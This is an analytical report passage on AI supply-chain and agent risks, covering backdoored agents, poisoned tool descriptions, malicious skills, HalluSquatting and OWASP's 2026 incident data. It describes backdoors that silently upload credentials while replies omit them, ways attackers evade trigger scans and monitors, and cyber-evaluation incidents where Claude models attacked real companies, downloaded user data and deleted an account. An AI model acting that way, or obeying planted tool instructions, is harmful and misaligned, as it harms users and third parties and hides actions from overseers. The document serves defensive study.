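A malicious publisher has much more control. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) built a backdoored agent from open-weight Qwen models. They generated about 9,000 conversations in which an assistant did programming tasks by running commands, and made two copies of each. One copy had a date before 2026, while the other had a date in 2026 and an extra command that uploaded the user's credentials to an attacker. The assistant's final reply was the same in both and never mentioned the upload.

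After training on both sets, the agents made the malicious upload in at least 99.6% of requests dated 2026 and in no more than 0.6% of the others. In the main test, none of their replies mentioned the upload. The original model, shown the same upload, mentioned it more than 90% of the time, so the training caused the omission. The larger backdoored agent matched the original model's average score on 18 standard benchmarks. A company that chose this model for its scores and tested it in 2025 would have seen nothing wrong.

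An attacker may not need to retrain a model to plant a backdoor. Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, changed about 0.0002% of the parameters of Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, in under six minutes. The altered model produced a chosen word after a trigger, while its top prediction stayed the same at every position tested in eight ordinary prompts. The word was harmless, and the test didn't include an agent taking actions.

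### Malicious connectors and skills

The malicious connector imagined earlier, which changes an account number on the way to the bank, closely resembles a real one. In September 2025 the email service Postmark warned that someone had published an npm package called postmark-mcp in its name. The package let agents send email, and it gained users' trust over 15 versions. Version 1.0.16 then began secretly copying emails to an outside server. The connector's own code added the hidden recipient, so the attack didn't require manipulating a model.

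Attackers also publish malicious skills. Liu and colleagues examined 98,380 skills from two public registries and confirmed 157 as malicious, over half of them from a single actor. Some used scripts to steal credentials, while others used written instructions to manipulate the agent. The registries removed all 157. Koi's *ClawHavoc* (2026) found hundreds more malicious skills on another marketplace, most of which listed malware as a "prerequisite" for the user to install.

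In tool poisoning, the attacker puts instructions in a tool's description. Suppose the purchasing assistant uses a currency converter whose description says that, for compliance reasons, the assistant must first send its stored passwords to a certain address. The model reads the description whenever the application loads the list of tools, even if nobody wants to convert currency.

Shaikh and Montaruli tested such attacks in July 2026. They connected each agent to a legitimate server with tools for handling files and sending web requests, and to a malicious server with poisoned tools. They planted a fake secret in the agent's files, gave the agent a harmless task, and recorded whether anything reached a web server standing in for the attacker. The tests combined 18 models, 45 attack scenarios and 12 set-ups, of which 11 used an agent framework and one called OpenAI's interface directly.

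The attacks succeeded in 22.9% of the 9,215 runs that gave a clear result. A run counted as a success if the agent made a malicious tool call, such as one directed at the attacker's address. The secret verifiably reached the attacker in 255 runs, or about 2.8%. That figure understates the danger, because many of the malicious tools were dummies that recorded a call without sending anything.

The choice of model made by far the largest difference, as these selected results show.

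| Model | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| GLM-5 | 24.3% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 44.1% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

In four of the ten successful attacks on Claude Sonnet 5, the model identified the description as a prompt injection and then carried out the instruction anyway.

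None of the frameworks checked descriptions for malicious content, and in nine of the 12 set-ups the attacks succeeded between 23% and 26% of the time. The rate was lower for Pydantic AI, at 16.6%, because it does not allow two loaded tools to share a name, and some of the attacks reused the name of a legitimate tool.

The scenarios drew on published techniques, so the most resistant models may have seen similar attacks in training. The tests also used single requests. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *SEAL* that simple poisoned descriptions lose much of their effect over long tasks, but that an attacker can optimise the wording so the effect lasts.

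### Controls and their limits

A company can pin its packages by fixing the exact version of each one. A lock file also stores a checksum, a short string calculated from a file's contents, so the installer rejects an altered copy. Users of litellm's official Docker image escaped the attack because that image pins its packages. But pinning the fifteenth version of postmark-mcp would have protected a user only until the next upgrade.

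PyPI therefore also recommends waiting before installing new releases, for example by refusing any that are less than three days old. That would have kept out both malicious versions of litellm. The delay also holds up urgent security fixes unless the company makes exceptions, and it works only if someone else finds the malware during the wait.

Pinning is harder for anything that runs on another company's servers. The operator of a remote MCP server can change a tool's description after the customer has reviewed it. Shaikh and Montaruli suggest storing a checksum of each description and raising an alert when it changes. A provider can also update a hosted model without changing its name. Eight of the 18 models that Shaikh and Montaruli studied had no dated version in their identifiers.

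A digital signature shows that a file came from the holder of a particular key and that nobody has altered it since. PyPI supports signed records of how a release was published, which can reveal an upload that bypassed a project's usual process, as the malicious litellm versions did. LiteLLM has since begun signing its Docker images. However, a signature doesn't show how a model behaves, so a backdoored model signed by its own publisher would pass every check of its origin.

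An inventory of components, often called a software bill of materials, helps a company respond once someone has found a problem. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2* (2026), the public advisory for litellm, lists the two bad versions in a format that software can check against the inventory. An inventory without indirect dependencies would have missed the copy that reached FutureSearch through a connector. An inventory can't undo a theft, so LiteLLM told affected users to replace every secret on their machines. For a model, the inventory can record the file and its source, but there is no public list of hidden triggers to check it against.

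Review before installation catches only some malicious components. In the study by Liu and colleagues, an automated search for suspicious patterns flagged 4,287 skills, of which fewer than 4% proved malicious. To find those, the researchers had to run the skills in isolation with fake credentials and inspect 762 by hand. *MalSkills* (2026) reports 262 previously undisclosed malicious skills in three registries that claimed to run security checks. *Context Matters* (2026) reports that the share of skills flagged as suspicious ranges from 6% on one marketplace to 46.8% on another, which suggests that many warnings may be false alarms.

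Tool descriptions are also hard to screen, even though they are short. Shaikh and Montaruli built a scanner that looked for commands, encoded text and unusual length. It stopped 20 of their 45 attack scenarios and wrongly flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions. Many of the attacks it missed used another language, resembled a company policy, or put the instruction somewhere other than the description.

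Reviewing a model for backdoors is harder still. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a method that recovered part of the trigger from the weights of all 14 ordinary backdoored models. When an attacker adapted the training to avoid the scan, the method recovered no part of the trigger from any of 16 models. In *ToxScreen* (2026), three automatic search methods never found the trigger. Testing a list of candidate phrases did find it, but this works only if the right phrase is on the list.

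Isolation limits the damage when other controls fail. LiteLLM is separating its tests, security scans and publishing so that a compromised scanner can no longer read the publishing credentials. However, a component may do harm with only the access it needs. An email connector has to handle email, so postmark-mcp could copy messages without extra rights. Sandboxing a tool also doesn't stop its description from reaching the model.

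Checking each action before it runs can help against both poisoned descriptions and backdoored models. Pallakonda and colleagues tested a monitor that examined every tool call and, for suspicious ones, used a second model to judge whether the user's request justified them. The monitor caught every malicious upload and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate calls. All the uploads used the same command, so the test doesn't show how well the monitor would handle varied attacks.

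### How well supply-chain exposure fits with permissions

The proposed division groups supply-chain exposure with excessive permissions because an organisation chooses what to install. The litellm compromise fits this grouping well. The malware did not need a model, so a more resistant model would have made no difference. The remedies were to remove the package, replace the stolen secrets and restrict what each program could read.

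Framework makers see poisoned connectors as a matter of trust too. Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports of weaknesses to four organisations, which rejected them all. Microsoft replied that an attacker "must already control the MCP server" and that its documentation describes such servers as trusted. deepset, which makes the Haystack framework, expects users to vet outside servers themselves. It is fair to say that users decide which servers to trust, but the result of the same decision varied from 0.4% to 49.7% depending on the model. Zhou and colleagues class tool poisoning as a form of indirect prompt injection. It belongs under both supply-chain exposure and prompt injection, because a company can eliminate the threat by removing the connector or reduce it by using a more resistant model.

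A backdoored model fits the permissions group least well. The purchasing assistant's owner can list and test every right its bank login has, but can't list the conditions that will change the model's behaviour. When the backdoor activates, the model requests something nobody asked for, much as it does after a prompt injection. But if the trigger is only the date, there is no hostile message for an input filter to catch.

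The owner still decides which model to use and what it can access, so the remedies resemble those for excessive permissions. But while the owner can withdraw an unnecessary permission to make payments without losing anything, the assistant can't work without a model, so the owner must still place some trust in a supplier even after removing everything the task doesn't need.

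## Cases that cross the division

Backdoored models and poisoned tool descriptions have already made model-behaviour risks harder to distinguish from granted-permission risks. One way to find out how much this matters is to apply the legal "but for" test to a harmful event, asking of each contributing factor whether the harm would still have happened without it.

Applying it fairly means replacing the faulty factor with a sound one and changing nothing else. A hostile email becomes an ordinary one, an invented name becomes the correct one, and an excessive permission is reduced to what the task needs.

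Some events fall clearly on one side of the division. The litellm theft involved only components and access. The models behind the false bug reports to curl had no access to curl's systems, so there was none to withdraw. Only a correct answer, or a person who checked the answer, would have helped.

The test has two known weaknesses. First, several factors can pass it at once. The £4,200 reaches a stranger only if the email fools the assistant and the bank accepts the payment, so stopping either one prevents the loss. Second, factors that are plainly dangerous can fail it. If two hostile emails arrive on the same morning and either would have worked alone, removing just one does not prevent the loss.

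### HalluSquatting

Programmers publish projects on GitHub, a code-hosting site, at addresses that combine the owner's name with the project's name. People usually remember only the project's name, so when someone asks a coding assistant to download it, the model has to supply the owner's. If the model guesses wrong and an attacker has registered the address it guessed, the assistant downloads the attacker's files.

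Spira, Cohen and colleagues call this attack HalluSquatting in *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026). It extends slopsquatting from packages to whole projects and agent skills, and adds planted instructions that the agent may carry out through its terminal. The attacker targets projects that many people are downloading and registers the wrong addresses that models most often give for them.

The researchers first asked six models for the download command for 15 projects, 100 times each. For five well-known projects from 2013 to 2018, the models gave a wrong address 0.9% of the time. For ten projects that first appeared in 2025, they did so 92.4% of the time, probably because most of those projects were too new to be in the training data. In 27% of the answers about the newer projects, the model named an owner who did not exist, so anyone could have taken that name.

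They then tried the whole attack on six coding assistants, using one recent project and 20 trials per assistant. To protect other users, they put a harmless copy of the real project at the wrong address and added the hostile files only on their own machine. The table shows the results for a planted script that imitated the theft of passwords and keys.

| Assistant | Downloaded the wrong project | Also ran the script | Overall success |
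|---|---|---|---|
| Windsurf | 20 of 20 | 13 | 65% |
| Cline | 11 of 20 | 9 | 45% |
| Copilot Chat | 7 of 20 | 7 | 35% |
| Cursor CLI | 17 of 20 | 6 | 30% |
| Cursor | 7 of 20 | 5 | 25% |
| Gemini CLI | 10 of 20 | 4 | 20% |

Three personal assistants that install skills from ClawHub, a public marketplace, did worse. A planted skill gave the researchers control of the terminal in 40% to 100% of trials, depending on the assistant and the model. The rate was lowest with GPT-5.4 Codex, the only model that fully inspected the skill's scripts before running them.

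Calling the skill errors hallucinations is slightly misleading, because a skill's displayed title on ClawHub can differ from the identifier needed to install it. Even a user who copied the title exactly could send the assistant looking for something that did not exist. The samples are also small, newer models have since replaced most of those tested, and the harmless copies never had to pass either site's malware checks.

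The counterfactual question can be put to each ingredient.

The assistant would have downloaded the real project if it had used the right address. In 1,381 usable runs of Cursor CLI, the address was wrong 99.1% of the time when the assistant did not search the web first and 6.6% of the time when it did. The researchers did not assign searches at random, so other differences may explain some of this gap, but they are very unlikely to explain most of it. Even after searching, the assistant got the address wrong about half the time for one project that shared its name with others.

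**The attacker's component.** If nobody had registered the wrong address, the download would have failed with an error message.

Without the planted instructions, the assistant would have fetched a stranger's copy of the project and done nothing more with it. But the attacker could have caused similar harm without injection, by hiding malware in the program and waiting for the user to run it. It is also debatable whether all the planted text was an injection. One version was a plausible setup guide that never mentioned AI and recommended running a checking script. A user who asks how to run the project presumably wants the assistant to follow the setup guide.

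The assistant needed terminal access to run the script, but a coding assistant also needs it for much of its work, so this access is not clearly excessive. Blocking one command may not be enough to stop data from being sent out. ZeroClaw, one of the personal assistants, blocks a command that agents commonly use for this, but in the tests its agent instead opened the user's browser at the researchers' address, with the conversation written into the link.

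The attack, as the researchers built it, required all four factors, which come from both sides of the division. A database that allowed only one cause per incident would omit three of them.

OECD's *HalluSquatting Attack Exploits AI Coding Assistants to Spread Botnet Malware* (2026) is an AI-generated entry in the organisation's incident monitor. The monitor's software wrongly classified the research it describes as an incident with realised harm, although the attack had only taken place under the researchers' control.

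### Harmless instructions that raise hallucination

The react-codeshift skills that Eriksen found contained one invented package name. A skill can also make a model invent more names without containing any.

In *Harmless Yet Harmful*, Hsu, Yu and colleagues (2026) began with an ordinary Python programming skill from a public marketplace. A program rewrote it repeatedly, tested each version on a model, and kept the versions that led the model to invent the most packages. The resulting skills encouraged the model to be imaginative and thorough. They named no packages and contained no instructions that a reader would recognise as malicious.

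The share of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's answers to one set of programming questions that contained an invented package rose from 4.54% with the original skill to 78.99% with the altered one. For a smaller Qwen model on another set of questions, the rate rose only from 14.77% to 15.32%. GPT-5's rate rose from 1.28% to 29.29% with a skill that the researchers had tuned on the larger Qwen model, so an attacker may not need access to the model the victim uses.

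Encouraging creativity caused most of the effect. On a different set of questions, it alone raised the larger Qwen model's rate from 3.53% to 44.60%, while asking only for exhaustive answers left the rate almost unchanged at 3.57%. The altered skill also made the model repeat the same invented names more often, which helps an attacker decide which names to register.

Only one of the six skill scanners in the study flagged the altered skills, and the researchers then found versions that it did not flag either. Another scanner rated the original skill as high risk but the altered ones as low risk.

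The tests measured text from mostly small or older models, and no agent installed anything. Still, the method is hard to fit into the definition of prompt injection, because the user installed the skill and wanted the model to follow it. Asking a model to be imaginative is reasonable advice in many settings, and an honest author might write the same sentence without knowing its effect on package names. Hsu and colleagues treat their method as distinct from prompt injection for this reason. It is an attack because the author plans to register the names afterwards, and a scanner cannot find that plan in the text.

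The counterfactual question has no yes-or-no answer here, because the model sometimes invents packages anyway. If the rate is *p*₀ without the instruction and *p*₁ with it, and the instruction never prevents an error that would otherwise have occurred, then the share of bad answers that the instruction is responsible for is

1 − *p*₀/*p*₁

This calculation gives 94% for the rise from 4.54% to 78.99%. A subtler version of the skill, written to look natural to a human reviewer, raised the same model's rate only to 9.85%, which gives 54%. A company that found an invented package in its code after using the subtler skill could conclude little more than that the skill was slightly more likely than not to have caused it.

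A skill that does harm only by making an agent's model hallucinate more often still belongs with supply-chain exposure, because it is an outside component. If the owner removed the skill, the model would still make errors at its usual rate. Letting the agent install only reviewed packages would stop both the extra errors and the usual ones from reaching the computer.

### Claude models that broke into real systems

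On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. Anthropic then reviewed its own tests. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes three cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth in September.

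All four happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a simulated target and retrieve hidden text. Irregular, a company that builds such tests, had set up the environments. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Anthropic had also switched off the safeguards against hacking that its released models have, as is usual in these tests.

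- Claude Mythos 5 read in a document that its fictional target would install a Python package that did not exist on PyPI. It registered the name and uploaded a malicious package. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 could not find the flag on its assigned target, so it attacked a real company with a nearly identical name. It downloaded users' data and deleted an account.
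- An internal research model lost its target when the environment shut down. It attacked unrelated systems nearby and stopped after recognising a real company's name.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to abandon the task, but the command to do so did not work, and it later broke into a third party's machine.

Isolation from the internet easily passes the counterfactual test, since Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been sealed as intended. In July, it had judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than a model failure.

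By September it had changed its mind about the models. Its researchers had rerun them from chosen points in the records with the evidence altered. In reruns that began when Mythos 5 was about to commit to the upload, stronger signs of a real network raised the share in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead in about 45% either way. Telling it bluntly that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route, although in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do so.

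Opus 4.7 already treated the company as real, but it also treated the attack as arranged by the exercise's organisers. Further proof that the company was real had no effect. A notice that access was not permitted cut the share of reruns in which the model engaged with the site from about 69% to 23%, and in most of those remaining it only read the site. A firmer note from the operator cut the share to zero.

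The models' conduct also passes the test, because the open connection would have led to no damage if they had stopped when the evidence warranted it. Anthropic names two faults in that conduct: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence to suit its task, and recklessness, a willingness to cause harm to finish it.

Replacing the model is not a fully reliable remedy. Claude Opus 5 declined to take the next step in every rerun from Mythos 5's decision point, but almost always took it in the research model's case. In a simulated version of the exercise, Opus 5 took severely harmful actions in 31% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in 33%, compared with 82% for Mythos 5. These models took such actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which was true in this test.

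None of the four categories accounts for all of this. Nobody planted an instruction, so prompt injection does not apply. Hallucination seems to fit only partly. Mythos 5 repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation, but it was able to interpret the evidence. When the researchers showed the same evidence piece by piece to separate copies of the model, the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems, compared with about 1% for the model during the incident. Acknowledging that the evidence was real also made little difference to what the model did. Opus 4.7 did not mistake the real internet for a simulation, so that error does not explain its behavior.

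Outside observers focused mostly on access and suppliers. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes "a problem in the evaluation supply chain", because one partner had built every environment. *Anthropic AI Testing Mishap Underscores Need for Stronger Operational Controls, Experts Say* (Simmons, 2026) reports that security experts drew a lesson about operational controls and access management.

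Excessive permission is the best fit of the four, since the task did not need the internet. That category still does not cover the recklessness, which a separate case shows more clearly. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5 internet access deliberately for a test, not through a misconfiguration, and that the model took a series of unauthorised actions online.

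In two of Anthropic's incidents, the lack of a way to end the task also contributed. The early Opus 4.6 tried to give up eight times. When researchers replayed the research model's case with a command for ending the task without penalty, the model gave up every time within four turns of losing its target. Giving these models one more function would probably have prevented harm, whereas the usual remedy for excessive agency is to remove functions.

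The division therefore needs a third kind of model-behaviour risk, in which the model causes harm while pursuing a task that someone legitimately assigned. Other examples are the agent that deleted Jason Lemkin's database during a code freeze and the agents that took administrator rights because an ordinary tool had briefly failed.

### Repeated exposure: an illustrative calculation

The two sides should be kept apart because their remedies work differently when a system faces the same danger many times. The figures in this example are invented.

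Suppose the purchasing assistant reads 500 hostile emails in a year, and each has the same independent probability *p* of persuading it to request a payment to a stranger. The probability that at least one of *n* emails succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a model receives *n* = 500 hostile emails a year and each independently has a *p* = 1% chance of fooling it, the chance that at least one succeeds is 99.3%. Reducing *p* to 0.1% still leaves a 39.4% chance. Keeping the yearly risk below 1% requires a model that is fooled by no more than about one hostile email in 50,000.

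If the bank pays only suppliers on an approved list and the assistant cannot edit that list, the probability of paying a stranger is zero for any *p* and any number of emails, as long as the bank's rule works. But the assistant can no longer pay a new supplier on the day the first invoice arrives, and a genuine supplier that changes banks has to wait for a person to update the list before it can be paid.

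The Claude incidents show that enforcement can be missing without anyone noticing. If there is a 2% chance that someone has misconfigured the bank's rule for the whole year, the yearly risk is 2% of the earlier figures, or about 2.0% when *p* is 1% and 0.8% when *p* is 0.1%. The rule reduces the risk far more than the better model does, but the better model is still worth having in case the rule is absent. This multiplication assumes that a misled assistant cannot affect the rule. That assumption may fail for a capable model with hacking skills, since OpenAI's models got out of their test environment by exploiting a previously unknown vulnerability.

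It is also doubtful that attempts succeed or fail independently. In the HalluSquatting tests of recent projects, 53 of the 60 combinations of model and project produced a wrong address every time. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the assistant has a weakness that all 500 emails exploit, and that otherwise none of them works. The average is still five successes a year, but the chance of any loss falls from 99.3% to 1%. If the weakness exists, all 500 emails succeed, and every other company using the same model is exposed at the same time.

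Correlation between a model's decisions can also make matters worse. Anthropic reran its research model from the moment the model recognised a real company, and it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If each set of ten actions carried an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would have a 43% chance of stopping within 100 actions and would almost certainly stop eventually. If its decisions were strongly correlated, it might never stop. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

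### What the division sorts

The division is a poor way to sort incidents, since all three of these cases involve both sides, but it sorts contributing causes better. The open internet connection and the reckless model are separate faults, and fixing one would leave the other in place. Even so, the skill that encourages imagination is hard to place, and a category for recklessness had to be added for this case.

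The division works best for remedies. Changing the model makes a bad request less likely, while withdrawing a permission makes an action impossible as long as the restriction is enforced. Some remedies combine the two. For example, Spira and colleagues suggest building a rule into the download tool so that it always searches before fetching a project. Software can guarantee the search, but the model still has to choose the right result.

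The strongest argument for considering these risks together is that attacks can cross the categories, and organisations can use the categories to pass a problem along. When Spira and colleagues reported HalluSquatting, GitHub attributed the risk to hallucination and the behaviour of agents. Anthropic replied that its programme excluded hallucinations and that the assistants were other companies' products. Cursor's programme excluded prompt injection. Under OpenClaw's policy, a trusted user who installs a skill is also trusting whatever it does afterwards. Most of these replies only settled whether a report qualified for a reward, and each company was right that someone else could have stopped the attack. Google did file a bug, and Cline said it would consider warnings. But a user whose computer had been taken over would have found most of the companies involved attributing the problem to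 something outside their control.

To consider the four risks together, a company could start with the harmful action, such as a payment to a stranger, and list everything that has to go wrong for it to happen. It could then prevent whichever of those failures costs least to prevent, and a second one in case the first fix fails. This is a better way to examine an incident or plan a test than assigning it to one of the four categories.

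Once the list exists, the division helps to determine who can make each repair, as ClawHub's reply shows. ClawHub accepted that invented identifiers are a supply-chain risk for agents, and separated the assistant's error in choosing a name from the marketplace's job of blocking malicious uploads. Under the changes it was considering, the marketplace would reserve the names that models are likely to get wrong, and assistants would have to look up a skill's details before installing it.

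## What recorded incidents show

The companies that received the HalluSquatting report each had to decide whether it fell into a category they handled. People who compile incident databases also have to categorize every record, and their choices affect which risks look common. OWASP used several such databases when it ranked the risks of LLM applications in 2026.

### How OWASP made its 2026 list

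OWASP based earlier editions of the list on practitioners' judgement alone. For the edition it published in early August 2026, it also collected 7,714 incidents. The software-security company ReversingLabs reports that OWASP built classifiers to read the records, and that 6,639 of the records contained enough detail to sort.

Rock Lambros, one of the list's two leaders, names the four sources of the 7,714 "incidents" in RockCyber's *Two witnesses disagree about prompt injection* (2026). Three are databases of software vulnerabilities (CVE, GitHub Security Advisories and OSV), and the fourth, AIAAIC, is a public collection of incidents and controversies involving AI. The count therefore includes flaws that researchers found before anyone came to harm.

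Practitioners' votes make up 75% of the ranking and incidents 25%. According to ReversingLabs, the project's leaders did not want one noisy year of data to override practitioners' collective judgement, but they considered 25% enough to move an entry when votes and incidents differed widely.

Some summaries say hundreds of practitioners voted, but Lambros puts the number at roughly 29. The larger figure may refer to everyone who worked on the document, since OWASP credits "hundreds of AI security experts" with contributions. With so few voters, a few different ballots could have changed the order of risks with similar support.

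The four risks ranked as follows.

| Risk | OWASP's category | 2025 rank | 2026 rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Prompt injection | 1 | 1 |
| Hallucination | Misinformation | 9 | 7 |
| Excessive permissions | Excessive agency | 6 | 3 |
| Supply-chain exposure | Supply chain | 3 | 4 |

Supply chain lost a place only because excessive agency overtook it, so its fall doesn't mean that the risk became smaller.

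Lambros reports the overall agreement between votes and incidents as a Cohen's kappa of 0.20. This statistic corrects for agreement that would occur by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The 90% confidence interval runs from −0.16 to 0.57, so the data are compatible with both chance-level and moderate agreement.

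Published accounts differ on where the votes and the recorded incidents matched most closely. Michael Bargury of Zenity said it was on excessive agency. Citadelo's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports full agreement near the top of the list only for sensitive information disclosure (leaks of confidential data). Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) makes both claims. But in all three accounts, the votes and incidents broadly match in showing that excessive agency is a serious problem.

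### Why so few injections appear in the databases

Voters ranked prompt injection first, but on incidents alone it would have ranked 12th, outside the top ten. An average of those ranks, weighted 75% to votes and 25% to incidents, would be 3.75, which is worse than the score of any risk that came second or third on both measures. OWASP must therefore have combined the two measures differently, perhaps by using scores that reflected the size of prompt injection's lead in the vote.

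OWASP attributes the low number of recorded prompt injection incidents to a "defense effect": "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database" (quoted in Infosecurity Magazine, *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*).

For attacks, the count can be written as

recorded incidents = *N* × *p* × *r*

where *N* is the number of attempts, *p* is the share that succeed, and *r* is the share of successes that end up in a database under the heading of prompt injection. OWASP's explanation is that *p* is low, but a low *N* or *r* would produce the same count.

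Attacks on the newest models succeed much less often than they used to, which is some evidence that defences have lowered *p*. However, Nasr and colleagues broke most of the defences they tested in 2025. Steve Wilson, who leads the list with Lambros, told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their injection techniques faster than models are learning to detect them. If he is right, defences are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

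The defence explanation also fits vulnerability databases poorly, because defenders who look hard for flaws find more of them and add entries. EchoLeak has a CVE number because researchers found and reported it, even though it had no known victims. Intense work against injection could therefore have raised the count in three of OWASP's four sources.

Successful injections may also be hard to detect. Lambros points out in his RockCyber article that monitoring systems usually look for errors, repeated attempts and malformed output, but a model following a planted instruction produces a fluent, confident answer. In the EchoLeak attack, the employee would have asked an ordinary question and received a reply, with no obvious sign that data had left the company.

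Even a detected prompt injection may not fit vulnerability databases. Lambros notes that a CVE entry describes a specific flaw in a specific version of a product. Prompt injection often has no faulty version and no patch, and the vendor may deny that anything is broken. Cursor's bug bounty programme, for example, excluded prompt injection, and reports that a vendor rejects are less likely to become public advisories.

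Some victims may know what happened and stay silent, since a company has little reason to announce that a stranger's email took control of its assistant. Europe's newest reporting deadlines began to apply on 11 September 2026, but Constantin (2026), in *The hardest AI security problems*, describes them as not aimed at such cases. Unreported cases leave no public trace, so it is difficult to judge how much this silence matters.

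Attackers may also prefer easier methods, which would make *N* low. Whoever compromised litellm, for example, did not have to fool a model. Criminals also seem to have been slow to take up slopsquatting, although registering a package name is free.

### The same kind of record with several labels

Databases may also contain injections but classify them by their consequences. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on this.

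A search of the GitHub advisories published between January 2025 and January 2026 for terms such as "llm", "openai", "langchain" and "mcp" found 295 advisories affecting 133 packages. The researchers read each package's documentation, excluded 35 advisories whose packages had little to do with LLMs, and drew a random sample of 100 from the remaining 260. Two researchers independently labelled each sampled advisory with one or more categories from OWASP's 2025 list, then settled their differences. Their initial agreement was good (kappa = 0.76).

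| OWASP category | Advisories out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Supply chain | 44 |
| Excessive agency | 20 |
| Prompt injection | 18 |
| Misinformation | 0 |

Injection ranked third here, compared with 12th in OWASP's data. One reason may be that an advisory could have several labels, as 37 did. Of the 18 injection cases, ten were also labelled as excessive agency and ten as improper output handling, which means using a model's output without checking it.

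In one of these cases, an attacker's prompt influenced the values that a model passed to a tool. The surrounding software sent them unchecked to a component that ran commands. An advisory for such a flaw classifies it as command injection, a conventional weakness much older than LLMs. GitHub's advisory format has no field to show that a model was involved. Someone who had to pick a single category could reasonably choose excessive agency or improper output handling, and the incident would then not be counted as prompt injection.

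Misfiling could therefore plausibly explain part of the gap, but the two studies aren't directly comparable. OWASP used four databases and automatic classifiers, while Shifat and colleagues used one database and human readers. The studies aren't fully independent either, because OWASP's corpus also includes GitHub advisories.

The high figure for supply chain partly reflects the choice of data. Every advisory concerns a package published for others to use, so almost any flaw in it is a supply-chain risk for someone. If a company gave its in-house AI purchasing assistant the finance director's bank login, that mistake would never appear in a GitHub advisory. The 20 cases of excessive agency are therefore weak evidence of how often companies grant too much access.

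### Why misinformation looks so common

Votes and incident data differed most on misinformation. According to Invicti, it ranked near the bottom in the vote but near the top in the incident data. It rose only two places because incidents had a quarter of the weight.

Invicti suggests that many teams still think of a false answer as something a person reads in a chat window, although models now use their answers to call tools and write code. In its example, an assistant invents a vulnerability and files an urgent ticket, and an engineer spends three hours looking for the flaw. The curl team has lost time to false reports in practice.

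Another explanation is that harm databases count errors that aren't security incidents. If a chatbot gives a customer the wrong opening hours, the customer may make a wasted trip, but the error doesn't expose data or damage a system. A security specialist ranking security risks could reasonably ignore this case, even though a database of AI harms could reasonably include it.

The GitHub sample supports this explanation. None of its 100 randomly chosen advisories involved misinformation, so the true share is probably below about 3%. If CVE and OSV are similar, most of OWASP's misinformation cases must have come from AIAAIC, the only one of its four sources that isn't a vulnerability database. Shifat and colleagues caution that the zero may reflect how people report flaws rather than an absence of the risk. A hallucination, like a prompt injection, is rarely a defect in one version of a package.

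Some of the AIAAIC cases may still be security incidents, for example if a false answer led to a changed ledger or an installed package. The voters may therefore have ranked this risk too low, even if the incident count overstates it.

False answers are also easier to notice than injections. A customer can discover that a chatbot gave the wrong opening hours and complain, and a journalist may write about it. An employee may never learn that an injected instruction made their assistant send a file to a stranger. False answers would therefore appear more often in public incident records even if both failures were equally common.

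Both of these large gaps concern model-behaviour risks. This fits how vulnerability databases work, since they mainly record defects in components that someone can identify and repair. A malicious package is such a defect, but these databases have no obvious category for a model's tendency to follow instructions planted in an email or to invent an account number.

### Evidence that could settle the question

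The explanations for the low injection count make different predictions, so researchers could test them.

| Explanation | Possible test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Defences work | Compare attack logs from well-defended and poorly defended applications | Similar numbers of attempts, but far fewer successes against the well-defended ones |
| Injections go unnoticed | Audit a random sample of old agent sessions | Successful injections that nobody had detected |
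| Victims stay silent | Compare public records with confidential insurance claims | Many more cases in the claims |
| Attackers prefer easier methods | Set up decoy agents with fake secrets and publish their email addresses | Few injection attempts |
| Databases file injections under their consequences | Relabel a sample of records with every contributing cause | A large rise in the injection count |

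Relabelling would be the easiest test, because OWASP already has the records. The defence test needs data on failed attacks, which companies rarely publish. More than one explanation could be right, since a company may stop most injections, miss some of the rest and not disclose the ones it finds.

OWASP could rank misinformation separately in each incident database. If it ranked near the top only in AIAAIC, the choice of sources would explain most of the gap. Someone could then count how many of those misinformation cases affected the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system.

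### What a count cannot measure

An incident count gives every record the same weight. The litellm compromise, a mass theft of credentials, has one OSV advisory, and EchoLeak, a flaw that Microsoft fixed in time, has one CVE entry, so the two would count equally.

Mend.io's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) concludes from the misinformation result that "the most expensive failures" have no attacker. The ranking may show that such failures are common, but it doesn't measure their cost.

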